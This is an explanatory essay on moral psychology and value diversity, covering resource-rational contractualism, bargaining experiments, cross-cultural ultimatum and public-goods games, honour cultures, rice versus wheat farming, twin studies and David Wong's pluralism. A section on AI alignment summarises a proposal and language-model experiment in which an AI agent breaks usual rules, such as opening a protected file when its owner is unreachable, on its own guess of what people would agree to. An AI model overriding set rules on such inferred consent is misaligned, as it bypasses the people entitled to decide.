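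| **Which actions are allowed** | A parliament passes a law | Ask what would happen if everyone did it | Follow the rule against taking other people's things |

The method at the top left is the most accurate and takes the most effort. The one at the bottom right, following a rule, takes almost no effort because it doesn't require thinking about what anyone wants or what will happen. Virtual bargaining means guessing what someone would agree to, as doctors do when they operate on an unconscious patient. Universalization means asking what would happen if everyone did the same.

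A rule can be too narrow or too broad. Levine and colleagues imagine a rule against stealing from a woman in a floral dress at a particular café on 7 May. It would never give the wrong answer, but it would hardly ever apply. The rule "Don't do anything!" applies everywhere and is usually wrong. A rule is worth having if the thinking it saves outweighs the harm from its mistakes.

Other psychologists see moral rules as shortcuts to the greatest total welfare. Levine and colleagues think that promises are better explained as shortcuts to agreement. If the rule were meant to maximise welfare, Ana could break a promise to Ben whenever somebody else would gain more than he lost. Most people think she needs his permission, or at least good reason to believe he would give it. Levine and colleagues make a similar point about how much weight people give to each other's welfare. A kindergarten teacher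 puts his pupils first at work and his elderly parents first when he visits them on holiday. This is odd if he is simply adding up welfare, but makes sense if he has in effect agreed to look after the children during school hours.

If rules are shortcuts, people should depart from them when negotiating again is worth the effort. Levine and colleagues expect this in unusual situations, when the stakes are high, and when someone suspects he would get a better deal. They also expect people to make exceptions that fit a rule's purpose. For example, customers in a coffee shop will let someone go to the front to replace a wrong order, because she has already waited, but they won't let someone do so just because he is in a hurry.

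An outsider can use the same reasoning to make sense of an unfamiliar custom. Levine and colleagues describe a traveller in a village where people may take as much water as they like from a nearby well, but only one bucket a week from a distant one, or one a day if they are pregnant or sick. The traveller can infer that the distant water is scarce and probably cleaner. Some customs that seem to reflect strange values may therefore reflect ordinary interests under local constraints. But the inference works only if the villagers adopted the rule for everyone's benefit, and not, say, because a chief wanted the good water for himself.

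### Experiments on imagined agreements

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, tested virtual bargaining with a story in which a stranger offers someone a large sum, such as $1 million, to paint a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour can't be reached. Painting it breaks the rule that only owners may alter their property. A substantial share of participants still found it acceptable if the sum was large enough to compensate the neighbour. Participants were more willing to accept it when the neighbour sounded like a reasonable person who would probably agree. They also thought it better to give money to the neighbour than to a charity or to the victim of a similar act elsewhere. This preference is hard to explain if people were only adding up welfare, since a charity could probably do more good with the money.

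In *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of story to test whether people save effort. They varied the stakes and fitted a mathematical model in which people follow the rule when the stakes are low and imagine a bargain when they are higher. According to Le Pargneux, about a third of the participants switched methods this way. Another third always imagined a bargain, and the rest always followed the rule.

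So the theory's central claim about effort describes only about a third of these people well. The result suggests a source of moral disagreement, because someone who always follows rules and someone who always imagines a bargain may disagree about the blue house even if they care equally about property and the neighbour. But it doesn't explain why a given person prefers one method. That preference might itself reflect the person's values, such as a greater respect for rules.

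Another experiment described a doctor with a queue of patients, who would usually be treated in order of arrival. The researchers varied the severity of the symptoms and the number of patients waiting. In this dilemma and a second one, people departed from the usual rule more as the stakes rose, while language models gave mixed results. The human results support the idea that people put more effort into a decision when more depends on it. They are weaker evidence for bargaining, since anyone trying to prevent as much suffering as possible would also treat the sickest patient first. In dilemmas about killing one person to save several, however, people often stick to the rule against killing even though the stakes are very high, perhaps because doing so makes them look trustworthy.

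Separating the two explanations requires a case in which the agreement differs from both the rule and the best total outcome. Le Pargneux and his colleagues designed a lottery game for this, as part of five experiments with 3,636 participants. A player could leave another player's ticket alone, as a rule against destroying property would require, or destroy it without permission, which released extra tickets. After destroying it, the player could share the extra tickets with the owner, keep them, or give tickets of higher value to a third player. Most participants judged it morally best to destroy the ticket and share the extra ones with the owner. The two players would probably have agreed to this if they could have talked, whereas the owner would have had little reason to agree to a gift to somebody else.

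The most direct test of the fallback calculation came from Le Pargneux and the psychologist Fiery Cushman, one of the originators of resource-rational contractualism. They wrote 12 scenarios in which two people both benefit if either of them does something unpleasant, such as travelling to a client's office or being dropped off second from a shared taxi. The characters differed only in how much they stood to gain from a deal, or in what they could do without one. In five experiments with five measures of moral judgment, participants favoured the character with more bargaining power. They found it more appropriate for that person to ask the other to do the unpleasant thing, or to refuse to do it themselves.

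This is good evidence that bargaining power affects what people consider right, as the $3 and $7 split would suggest. It doesn't yet show that bargaining power explains why cultures have different norms. To show that, someone would have to compare real communities where people's fallbacks differ but their interests are much the same, as the experimenters did with their scenarios.

Universalization also has some support. In one set of experiments that Le Pargneux reviews, someone wants to use a powerful new fishing hook on a lake. If a few people use it, they benefit, but if too many do, the fish die out. Participants judged the same act less acceptable when more people were interested in using the hook, even though the harm done by one person was no greater. Children aged 4 to 11 were also sensitive to the number of people interested. Neither a simple rule against the hook nor counting the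 consequences of one person's fishing would produce this pattern.

None of these experiments shows that people imagine a negotiation with offers and counter-offers. Le Pargneux thinks they probably rarely do, and usually go straight to an arrangement both sides would accept, as when two people lift a couch together without discussing who takes which end. Whether they imagine a negotiation matters little for predicting judgments in simple cases, but it matters more when the parties are strangers or have very different values, because people who guess quickly at what someone else would accept are then more likely to guess what they would accept themselves.

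### Disagreement and people who cannot bargain

Scholars published 27 commentaries on the theory in 2026. In their reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026), Levine and colleagues accept that the commentaries have clarified the theory's limitations, and they revise it in response. Three of these limitations bear on value diversity.

Levine and colleagues used the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of people renegotiating moral rules. At first many people accepted broad rules, such as isolating completely. Later they worked out exceptions, such as meeting a small fixed group or going without a mask outdoors. Fu and Mei, in *Moral flexibility without mutual benefits*, reply that the pandemic often produced lasting disagreement rather than a new consensus, which they blame on group loyalty, confirmation bias, and emotion.

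The objection is strong because renegotiation is supposed to explain how moral rules change. The theory can allow for some disagreement, since a young waiter and a retired teacher with weak lungs had different interests and would want different rules. But bargainers with different interests should still compromise if both would gain. Many disputes were also about facts, such as how well masks work. Levine and colleagues had themselves pointed out that people can't trade beliefs as they trade goods, although they can agree to act as if something were true. A court does this when it reaches a verdict that some people privately doubt. Governments could impose a common rule in much the same way during the pandemic, but people could obey it for years and still think it wrong.

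Concern for those who can't take part in any agreement raises a different problem. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that Levine and colleagues understate how many ordinary moral judgments their theory can't easily explain, including judgments about animals and people not yet born. Lloyd adds that they also overstate how many judgments the rival theories, based on rules or welfare, fail to explain.

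Levine and colleagues had conceded part of this. They said the theory doesn't cover people's duties to their own infants, who have no bargaining power, and may not cover some concern for distant strangers. They suggested two ways to extend it. People may apply an agreement too widely, like a shopkeeper who treats a tourist who will never return as courteously as a regular customer. Or they may be generous to those who can't bargain in order to impress those who can. Either suggestion could explain kindness to a neighbour's dog, but neither seems likely to explain why someone would give money anonymously to protect people who will live 500 years from now.

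One could instead include animals and future people in the formula by multiplying in their gains as well. A hen has interests, even if she can't make an offer. But somebody first has to decide that hens count, and Levine and colleagues leave open how people settle who is a party to a bargain. People and cultures differ a good deal on this. The theory could describe what follows once a vegetarian includes hens and a farmer doesn't, but it wouldn't explain why they differ. It is also unclear what fallback future people would have, since some of them will exist only if we choose one agreement over another.

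The last problem concerns people who have almost no bargaining power. If a worker has no other way to earn money and an employer could easily hire someone else, the Nash solution gives the worker very little. For example, if they have $10 to divide, and without a deal the worker would get nothing and the employer would get $9.80, the worker gets 10 cents. Both are better off than without the deal, but many people would call it exploitation. Levine and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that many people are also somewhat drawn to the opposite view, that any arrangement is acceptable if both sides freely agree to it.

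They suggest that people who object to the low wage may be thinking about a rule for the whole society rather than a single deal. People who don't know whether they will be workers or employers have reason to agree on a rule that protects the weaker side. The philosopher John Rawls called this choosing behind a veil of ignorance. The suggestion is plausible, but it gives the theory two answers to the same question. If people bargain knowing their fallbacks, the fair split in the earlier example is $3 and $7. If they bargain without knowing whose fallback will be $4, they may well prefer $5 each. Unless the theory specifies which bargain people will imagine, it can explain both the person who accepts the low wage as fair and the person who condemns it, but it can't predict who will do which.

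### A proposal for AI systems

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems use similar shortcuts when their decisions affect people with conflicting values. One attraction is that the same system could work in communities with different norms. It would take its rules from democratic institutions and local communities, treat each rule as a stand-in for an agreement, and look for the agreement behind the rule when a case is unusual. For example, a town may forbid noise after 10 p.m., but if everyone within earshot of a New Year's Eve party has agreed to it, the system could recognise an exception.

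To choose between methods, the system would estimate the Nash product that each method is likely to achieve, subtract the cost of using it, and pick the highest result. Levine and colleagues present this as one possible formalisation, but it is flawed because the choice of method can change with the currency unit. In the case where Ben could get $4 elsewhere, an even split of the $10 had a product of 5 and the best split had a product of 9. If finding the best split takes $5 worth of effort, that method scores 9 − 5 = 4, and the system should settle for the even split. If we count in cents, the products become 50,000 and 90,000 while the effort costs only 500, so the system should look for the best split.

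Levine and colleagues also ran an experiment with four language models and 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner is out of reach. In the easy half, following the usual rule and imagining a negotiation led to the same answer. In the hard half, everyone would benefit from breaking the rule. Models told to follow rules wrote short answers and did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote the longest answers. Models told to choose a method first came in between, and this seemed to help most with o4-mini, the smallest model in the experiment.

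However, the researchers wrote the cases and decided the correct answers themselves, using the contractualist solution. The results show that a short instruction can get a model to reason more or less like a contractualist, and that the model can save effort by doing so selectively, but not that people in different communities would accept its answers. Showing this would be hardest where a community's rules reflect unequal bargaining power. Levine and colleagues require agreements to be free of deception, manipulation and coercion, but a worker who accepts 10 cents because he has no alternative may not have suffered any of these.

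## Whether local conditions explain why values differ

To learn why real communities have different norms, researchers have to compare communities that live under different local constraints, such as different ways of getting food. Experiments with invented characters can't show this. Because any two places differ in some way, a good explanation has to identify a local constraint, show that values vary with it, and rule out other differences as the cause.

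### Dividing money in 15 societies

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, made such a comparison with the ultimatum game. One player receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another. If the second player accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. They play once, anonymously. University students offer 40 to 45 per cent on average, and refuse offers of 20 per cent about half the time. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

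Twelve field researchers ran the game with 564 pairs of people in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, with at least a day's wages at stake. Average offers ranged from 25 per cent among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Responses varied just as much. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers they received, many of them low, while the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, refused 43 per cent of offers of 20 per cent or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half about as often as low ones. They may refuse large offers because anyone in their villages who accepts a large gift owes the giver a favour.

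The researchers scored each society on two local conditions. One was how far people's livelihood depends on working with others outside the immediate family. The other was market integration, which combined how much people trade, how large their settlements are, and how many decisions they leave to someone above the household. To produce most of the rankings, the researchers stood in a line and compared their societies with their neighbours' until nobody needed to change places. Societies with higher scores made higher offers, and the two scores accounted for 47 per cent of the variance between the societies' averages. The equation that fitted best was:

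> average offer (%) = 26.1 + 2.1 × cooperation score + 1.2 × market score

| Society | Cooperation score | Market score | Predicted offer | Actual offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 7 | 9 | 52% | 57% |
| Orma, Kenya | 2 | 9.25 | 41% | 44% |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 4 | 1.25 | 36% | 33% |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 1 | 4.5 | 34% | 26% |
| Achuar, Ecuador | 1 | 2.5 | 31% | 43% |
| Quichua, Ecuador | 1 | 2 | 31% | 25% |

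The equation fits Lamalera well, where large crews hunt whales together and someone carefully divides each catch. It fails for the Achuar and Quichua, who live in the same place and often marry each other. The researchers paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of refusal, yet the Achuar offered far more. Mapuche farmers in Chile and their non-Mapuche neighbours have lived side by side for over a century, but they also behaved differently from each other in a game about contributing to a common fund.

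The two scores also explain little of the variation between individuals. Which society someone belonged to accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variance in individual offers, so if the scores explain roughly half of that, they explain perhaps 6 per cent of the total. Age, sex, education and wealth did not consistently predict offers either, and in most of the societies where the researchers checked, people who worked for wages offered about as much as those who didn't.

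A low offer may also reflect a proposer's guess about what the other player will accept rather than his idea of fairness. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, 2010) describes a second round of experiments that addressed this problem by including the dictator game, in which the second player has to take whatever she gets. The team also measured market integration more objectively, as the percentage of a household's calories that were bought. This ranged from zero among the Hadza to 100 per cent in Accra and in a town in Missouri. Market integration accounted for 52 per cent of the variation in average dictator offers across 15 populations, ten of them new to the project.

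This is good evidence that people who rely on markets treat strangers more equally, and it agrees with Enke's finding about trade and folklore. It doesn't establish which came first. Trade may teach people to be fair to strangers, but people who are already fair to them will also find it easier to trade. The games also measure only how people treat someone they know nothing about. A Machiguenga man who offers a stranger 15 per cent may be generous to his cousins, in which case he shares the value of fairness with people in Missouri but applies it to fewer people.

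### The same game in 16 cities

Local conditions might matter less where everyone buys food in shops. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, had 1,120 university students in 16 cities play a ten-round game in groups of four. In each round, every member received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a shared project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member, including those who had contributed nothing. If all four contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens. If three contributed everything and the fourth contributed nothing, the fourth earned 44 and the others earned 24 each.

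The students then played ten more rounds in which they could punish each other after seeing who had contributed what. A member could pay one token to take three from someone else. In earlier experiments in the United States and Western Europe, people had mostly used this power against free riders, and contributions had risen. In some of the 16 cities, however, people punished those who had contributed as much as they had, or more, about as harshly as they punished free riders. Herrmann and his co-authors call this antisocial punishment. The results for five of the cities show how much it mattered:

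| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Without punishment, students in Muscat contributed twice as much as students in Melbourne, so we can't conclude that people in Muscat care less about cooperation. The two groups responded differently to being able to punish. Across the 16 cities, people contributed less where there was more antisocial punishment, with a correlation of −.90. Revenge seems to explain some of this punishment, since people who had lost tokens to punishment in one round were more likely to punish cooperators in the next.

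The rules were the same in every city, so the differences must come from something the students brought with them. Herrmann and colleagues found less antisocial punishment in countries with a stronger rule of law and in those where people more strongly condemn tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging. The rule of law is a plausible local constraint, because people who can't rely on courts have more use for revenge. But disapproval of tax evasion is itself a value. It may help predict how people will punish, but it doesn't explain why some countries disapprove more than others.

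In *Culture and Cooperation*, Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni (2010) sorted the cities into six cultural areas, such as English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe, and reanalysed the results. Cultural area accounted for 3.9 per cent of the variance in contributions without punishment, and more than five times as much with punishment. They point out that modern societies hardly differ in market integration, so the conditions that predicted offers in small-scale societies can't explain these differences. They attribute the differences to history, religion, politics and values, but say that their analysis can't explain how the differences arose.

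### Herding and honour

An older theory links revenge to herding. *Psychocultural Mechanisms of the Propensity toward Criminal Homicide* traces it to John Shelton Reed, who asked why some counties in the American South had very high homicide rates around 1900 while others nearby did not. The violent counties tended to be those where people kept herds. Farmers have to work together to plant and harvest, and a field of maize is hard to steal. A single family can look after a herd, but a few thieves can take all of it overnight. Where there are no police, a herder is safer if everyone knows that he will retaliate, even over an insult.

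*Honor in the Wild* describes the work of the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who found that people in Montenegrin mountain villages regarded vengeance as a moral necessity for any man who wanted to keep a decent standing. This is a value in the full sense, and not just a strategy for keeping a useful reputation for toughness, because a man could feel bound to avenge his brother even when it would be safer to stay at home.

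The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen applied the theory to the South in *Culture of Honor* (1996), arguing that settlers from herding regions of Britain and Ireland had brought the value with them. *Honour across borders* notes that homicides arising from arguments have historically been more common in the South than in the North. *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (1996), by Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, reports laboratory tests of the theory. A man working for the researchers bumped into male students at the University of Michigan and swore at them. The stress hormone cortisol rose by 79 per cent in southerners and 33 per cent in northerners, compared with 42 and 39 per cent respectively among students who were not insulted. In another experiment, a large man walked straight towards each student down a narrow corridor. Southerners who had not been insulted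 usually stepped aside when he was about 2.7 metres away, but those who had just been insulted waited until he was within a metre.

Poverty can't easily explain these large differences, since all the men were students at the same university. The differences show that southerners respond differently to insults, but not that herding is the reason. Chu, Rivera and Loftin re-examined the county homicide rates in *Herding and Homicide* (2000) and found little support for the herding explanation once they allowed for poverty among white residents.

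The main rival explanation is weak government. *Honor in the Wild* says that honour cultures thrive where no central authority has a monopoly on force, and *The role of honour in interpersonal, intrapersonal and intergroup processes* lists both portable wealth and a weak rule of law as conditions. The two often occur together, because people tend to keep herds in mountains and dry plains where governments have trouble enforcing the law. Separating their effects would require comparing herders who have effective courts with farmers who don't. If the farmers prized revenge and the herders didn't, herding would matter less than the theory implies.

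Cao, Enke and colleagues tested the herding theory worldwide in *Herding, Warfare, and a Culture of Honor* (2021). The folklore of pre-industrial societies that relied more on herding put more emphasis on violence and revenge. The descendants of herders also say today that they are more willing to take revenge, and their groups have more frequent and more severe conflicts. This makes it less likely that the pattern in the South was a coincidence. However, among the Sangu of Tanzania, some of whom herd and some of whom farm, Henrich and colleagues found that farmers refused five of 20 ultimatum offers and herders only one. If herders were quicker to punish, we would expect them to refuse more often than farmers. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the difference could be chance with so few refusals, and turning down a poor offer is not the same as avenging an insult.

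### Rice and wheat

China offers a cleaner comparison, because people of the same nationality and ethnic group have farmed rice in the south and wheat in the north for centuries. Talhelm, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Large-Scale Psychological Differences Within China Explained by Rice Versus Wheat Agriculture* (2014) that farming rice makes people more interdependent. Paddy rice grows in standing water, so farmers have to build irrigation channels together and agree on when to flood and drain their fields. It also takes about twice as many hours of work as wheat, so neighbours often help each other plant and harvest. Wheat farmers can rely on rain and need less help.

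Researchers gave psychological tests to 1,162 Han Chinese students from different parts of China. In one test, students drew themselves and their friends as circles. Those from wheat provinces drew their own circle about 1.5 millimetres larger than their friends' circles, and those from rice provinces drew them the same size. Americans draw themselves about 6 millimetres larger, so the difference within China is real but modest. Students from rice provinces also distinguished more sharply between friends and strangers when they imagined rewarding or punishing someone for conduct in a business deal. Of the tests, this one comes closest to measuring a value, namely loyalty.

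Few of the students had farmed, so if rice farming caused the differences, it must have done so through what they learned from others. But southern China is also warmer than the north, and has had different dialects, diseases and trade. Talhelm and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on either side of the line between rice and wheat, and still found differences. That rules out much of the effect of climate, but families in neighbouring counties may still have had different histories for reasons unrelated to rice.

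*People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic than people assigned to farm wheat* (Talhelm and Dong, 2024) compares 234 people on two state farms in Ningxia, in northern China. After the Communist Party took power in 1949, the government sent people to work on state farms and gave them little say in which one. The two farms had almost the same climate and the same amount of land per person, but one grew rice and the other wheat. People on the rice farm drew themselves less prominently, favoured friends over strangers more, and more often grouped objects by their relationships, for example pairing a train with its tracks rather than with a bus.

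Of all the studies of livelihood, this one gives the best reason to think that a local constraint causes a difference in values. People who preferred to work closely with others couldn't choose to farm rice, and differences in latitude or ancient history can't explain the results. But the study covered only two farms. If the rice farm's manager also organised more communal work, for example, the study could not distinguish the manager's influence from the crop's.

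Rice farming and whaling both reward cooperation, but they don't seem to encourage quite the same values. The whalers of Lamalera were generous to an anonymous partner, while the people on the rice farm favoured their friends. Rice farmers depend on particular neighbours year after year, which gives them a reason to be loyal to those neighbours but no reason to treat everyone alike. So to predict what people will value, one has to know with whom they cooperate as well as how much.

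### Wealth, climate and disease

Other researchers look for conditions that can be measured in every country. Fischer (2021) used surveys of 64,491 people in 49 countries and 81,991 people in 58 countries, so he could check one set of results against the other. The surveys measured Schwartz's values with ten questions. He tested whether people's answers depended on their country's wealth, how demanding its climate is, how much disease its people face, and whether it combines cool weather with dependable water, which some theorists connect with the growth of individual freedom.

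The disease theory had the least support in Fischer's analysis. Parasites did not significantly predict the values of individuals, although earlier comparisons of countries had suggested that people who live with many parasites become more conformist and wary of outsiders, which would help them avoid infection. People in cool, well-watered regions gave more weight to universalism and benevolence, as recent theories had predicted. The effects of a demanding climate depended on education, which Fischer interprets to mean that educated people have the mental resources to treat a harsh climate as a challenge. If so, people living in the same climate do not all face quite the same constraint.

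Wealth had the most instructive results. Both richer countries and richer people gave more weight to openness to change. For the values of concern for others, the two effects were opposed: people in richer countries cared more about them, but richer people cared more about power and achievement. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose we subtract people's ratings of power from their ratings of universalism:

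| | Poorer half | Richer half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poor country** | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Rich country** | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

On average, people in richer countries care more about others, but within each country, richer people care less. The two kinds of wealth could easily have different effects, because a country's wealth brings schools, pensions and safer streets to nearly everyone, while a person's own wealth mostly changes her position relative to her neighbours.

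Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, argue that averages can also mislead because they describe a fictitious person in the middle and can hide how much people disagree. They prefer to count how many people fit each of ten typical rankings of values, and they link the differences they find between European countries to social and economic conditions. Their method shows disagreements within a country, although they still use it to explain differences between countries. In Fischer's results, personal income and education had strong effects of their own, so some of the relevant local conditions differ between households.

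### Related cultures and inherited values

In 1889, Francis Galton pointed out a statistical weakness in comparisons between societies. Societies often resemble each other because they have a common ancestor or have borrowed from each other, so they aren't independent cases. Suppose four societies herd animals and prize honour, and four others farm and do not. If all eight developed separately, a perfect match would happen by chance only one time in 70. But if the four herding societies descend from one group and the four farming societies from another, there are only two independent cases, and the match would happen by chance half the time. The common ancestor of the herders might have prized honour for reasons that had nothing to do with animals.

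Henrich and his team tried to allow for this by comparing people only with others on the same continent. The link between markets and fairness remained, but a link between religion and fairness disappeared. In the first analysis, Christians and Muslims had made higher offers than people with local religions, but nearly all the people with local religions came from a few populations. Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues (2023), in *Gods are watching and so what?*, later studied a related idea in up to 15 places and found that people whose god cares about morality were not reliably more generous in such games.

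But continents are only a rough guide to ancestry. In the first round, the Au had made surprisingly high offers for people who buy almost no food, so the team added another group from Papua New Guinea, the Sursurunga, who did the same. Market integration explains 52 per cent of the variation in dictator offers with both groups included, and 71 per cent without the Au. The strength of the evidence therefore depends a good deal on whether two societies from the same country count as one exception or two. Similarly, Gächter and colleagues found that cities in the same cultural area behaved much alike, so the 16 cities may provide closer to six independent cases than 16. Bendixen and colleagues warn that databases of anthropologists' records don't represent the world's cultures evenly, which is a problem for worldwide tests of herding that rely on them.

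People can also hold a value long after the conditions that produced it have gone. The southern students in Michigan had no cattle to protect and could have called the police. *Honor Values as Identity Content* says the conditions that once made honour necessary have mostly changed, but people in honour cultures remain more sensitive to threats to their reputation and take more risks to protect it. Southern states have higher rates of accidental death, which some researchers attribute to this risk-taking. *Wellbeing across the American Nations* divides the United States into regions that still differ according to who first settled them, with honour cultures in Appalachia and the Deep South.

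Researchers can separate inherited values from present conditions by studying the children of immigrants, who live in one country but whose parents learned their values in another. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn did this in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013). Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than working with a hoe, so in societies that used the plough, men tended to work in the fields and women at home. The descendants of these societies still have less equal views about women's work. This includes the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, who had probably never used a plough and had grown up under the same laws and in the same economy as the people they were compared with.

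A value can persist because parents teach it, or because nobody wants to be the first to abandon it. In an honour culture, a man who ignores an insult may lose his friends' respect even if all of them would prefer to live without feuds. He and his friends may be stuck in an equilibrium that suits none of them.

Persistence makes explanations from local conditions more plausible, since values need not match today's conditions, but it also makes them easier to protect from criticism. If lawyers in Atlanta prize honour, a defender of the theory can simply assume that their ancestors were herders. To avoid this, researchers need independent records of how people's ancestors lived, as Alesina and colleagues had for the plough. They also need to explain why some values last and others don't. On the Chinese state farms, differences appeared within about a generation after people started growing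 different crops. If values can change that quickly, it is puzzling that honour survived in the South for so long after herding declined there.

### People who share their surroundings

Siblings grow up with the same climate, ancestors and usually family income, but they disagree much more than they would if local conditions explained all value diversity. Surveys that compare variation within and between countries have found that most differences in values are between people in the same country. Researchers use twin studies to estimate how much of this variation is due to the family people grew up in.

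Researchers can estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. For example, identical twins' ratings of conformity might correlate .45 and fraternal twins' ratings .25. The simplest method assumes that both kinds of twin have equally similar surroundings, so the difference of .20 must come from the additional half of these genes that identical twins share. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of .40. Subtracting this from the identical twins' correlation of .45 leaves .05 for the home they share. The remaining .55 of the variation in ratings comes from whatever makes identical twins in the same home differ, including measurement error.

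The assumption that identical and fraternal twins grow up in equally similar surroundings may be wrong, because parents may treat identical twins more alike. Keller, Bouchard and colleagues avoided this problem in *Work Values* (1992) by studying 23 identical and 20 fraternal pairs who had grown up apart. They asked the twins how much they cared about things such as achievement, comfort, status, safety and autonomy in a job. On average, genes accounted for about 40 per cent of the variance, and surroundings and measurement error for the other 60. The sample was small, so the true figure could be much higher or lower, but the estimate is close to what larger reviews of twin studies find for other traits.

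Heritability describes differences between people, so it doesn't show how much of Ana's respect for autonomy comes from her genes. It would also change if people's surroundings did. If every child in a town had the same upbringing, genes would account for nearly all the remaining differences, though they would have no more influence on anyone than before. If half the children went to a monastery school and half to a military academy, the same genes would account for a much smaller share of the differences. And if a restless child seeks out adventurous friends who teach her to love risk, a twin study would count the friends' influence as genetic.

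The influence of a shared home also depends on age. In *Genetic and Environmental Transmission of Political Attitudes Over a Life Time*, Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009) found that the family had a growing influence on twins' political attitudes through adolescence, while genes had hardly any. Genes had a considerable influence once the twins left home in their early twenties. So parents may make their children's views alike only while the children live at home. This is a problem for the idea that families pass on values like honour unchanged for centuries, unless neighbours, schools and churches keep teaching those values after the children move out.

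How much remains unexplained depends on how accurate the questionnaires are. In the example with conformity, suppose that a quarter of the variance is error, because people would give somewhat different ratings if asked again next month. Then .30 of the .55 reflects real differences between people. Of all the real differences, genes account for 53 per cent, the shared home for 7 per cent, and other influences for 40 per cent. These other influences can include friends, teachers, illnesses, accidents of brain development, and being the twin whom a parent favoured. In *Nonshared Environment* (2000), Turkheimer and Waldron reviewed studies that had measured such differences between siblings directly. Each measured difference typically accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in how the siblings turned out, although these studies were mostly about personality, behaviour and ability,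 not values.

If these private histories also count as local constraints, the theory would fit any difference in values, because no two people have exactly the same history. It would explain a difference only if someone could identify which part of a person's history caused it and predict that another person with the same experience will come to value the same thing.

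## Wong's argument that human nature permits several sound moralities

A complete history of how two people came to disagree would not settle which of them is right. One grandmother may expect her grandchildren to settle near her, while another wants them to live wherever they like, perhaps because the two women were raised differently. David Wong argues that in some disagreements like this one, neither side is mistaken. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), he defends pluralistic relativism, the view that several moralities are true but many others are not. In an interview with Richard Marshall, *The Pluralist*, he says that debates about relativism tend to offer only two choices: either one morality is true or all are equally true.

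### The argument step by step

1. Morality is a part of culture with two functions. It promotes cooperation without relying on force, and it helps each person put conflicting motives in order.
2. A morality can fulfil these functions only if it suits human nature. People have physical and social needs, and their motives range from selfish to altruistic.
3. The functions and human nature together therefore rule some moralities out.
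4. They leave more than one. No single coherent morality gives the best expression to everything that people value.
5. A morality is true if it fulfils its functions and meets central human needs. It doesn't also have to match moral facts that exist independently of people.
6. So more than one morality is true.

Wong compares moralities to bridges. Engineers can't design a bridge however they like, because it has to get people across and be built from the available materials. But a stone arch and a suspension bridge can both carry traffic over the same river, so it would be odd to ask which is the true bridge.

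The fifth step is the most controversial. Someone who believes in independent moral facts could accept the first four and still hold that only one of the surviving moralities matches the facts. Wong rejects such facts because he wants an account of morality that fits psychology, anthropology and evolutionary biology. Diego Machuca explains in a review of *Natural Moralities* that this aim leads Wong to deny that moral properties are an irreducible part of the world.

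Where the constraints leave a choice open, a group's accepted norms determine what is true for its members. "You ought to live near your grandmother" may therefore be true when said in one village and false when said in another, but "You may enslave your neighbour because his race is inferior" is false in both.

### What the constraints rule out

Wong gives three constraints in the interview with Marshall. The philosopher Christopher Gowans describes a fourth in his review of *Natural Moralities* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

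| Constraint | Why Wong thinks every morality needs it | What it would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity: people return good for good | Self-interest runs deep, and people find it hard to keep helping if they get nothing back | A morality that expects some people only to give and lets others only take |
| Justifiability to the governed: nobody may use falsehoods to justify subordinating other people's interests | Morality developed as a way for people to cooperate willingly, without force or deception | Slavery or male rule defended by claims that some races, or women, are naturally inferior |
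| Accommodation: people try to stay on constructive terms with those they disagree with | Even people who share values disagree about what the values mean and which comes first | A morality that requires people to shun or coerce everyone who disagrees |
| Special duties to family and others close to one | Children need close care to become adults who can set priorities and carry out plans | A morality that requires parents to treat their own children exactly like strangers |

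Wong requires a morality to be justifiable to the people it governs, which separates him most clearly from relativists who think that whatever a society approves of is right in that society. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023), he quotes a lawyer named O'Connor, who defended slavery in 1859 by claiming that nature had denied black people the intellect to govern and the willingness to work. That claim is false, so a morality that depends on it fails Wong's requirement, even in a society where nearly everyone believes it.

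### Relationships and rights

Wong's main example of two kinds of sound morality contrasts those that put relationships and community first with those that put individual rights and autonomy first. He illustrates the contrast with the film *A Great Wall* (1986), in which a Chinese American family visits relatives in China. The daughter of the Chinese family learns about privacy from her American cousin and objects when her mother opens her letters. The mother doesn't understand why she should need permission to find out what is going on in her daughter's life.

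The daughter who wants privacy and the mother who wants to read her letters can both value parental concern and the daughter's independence. Wong thinks moral traditions, too, typically differ in how they rank the values they share. He finds relationship-centred moralities in many parts of the world, including Ubuntu ethics in southern Africa and the ethics of Native American peoples such as the Ojibwe.

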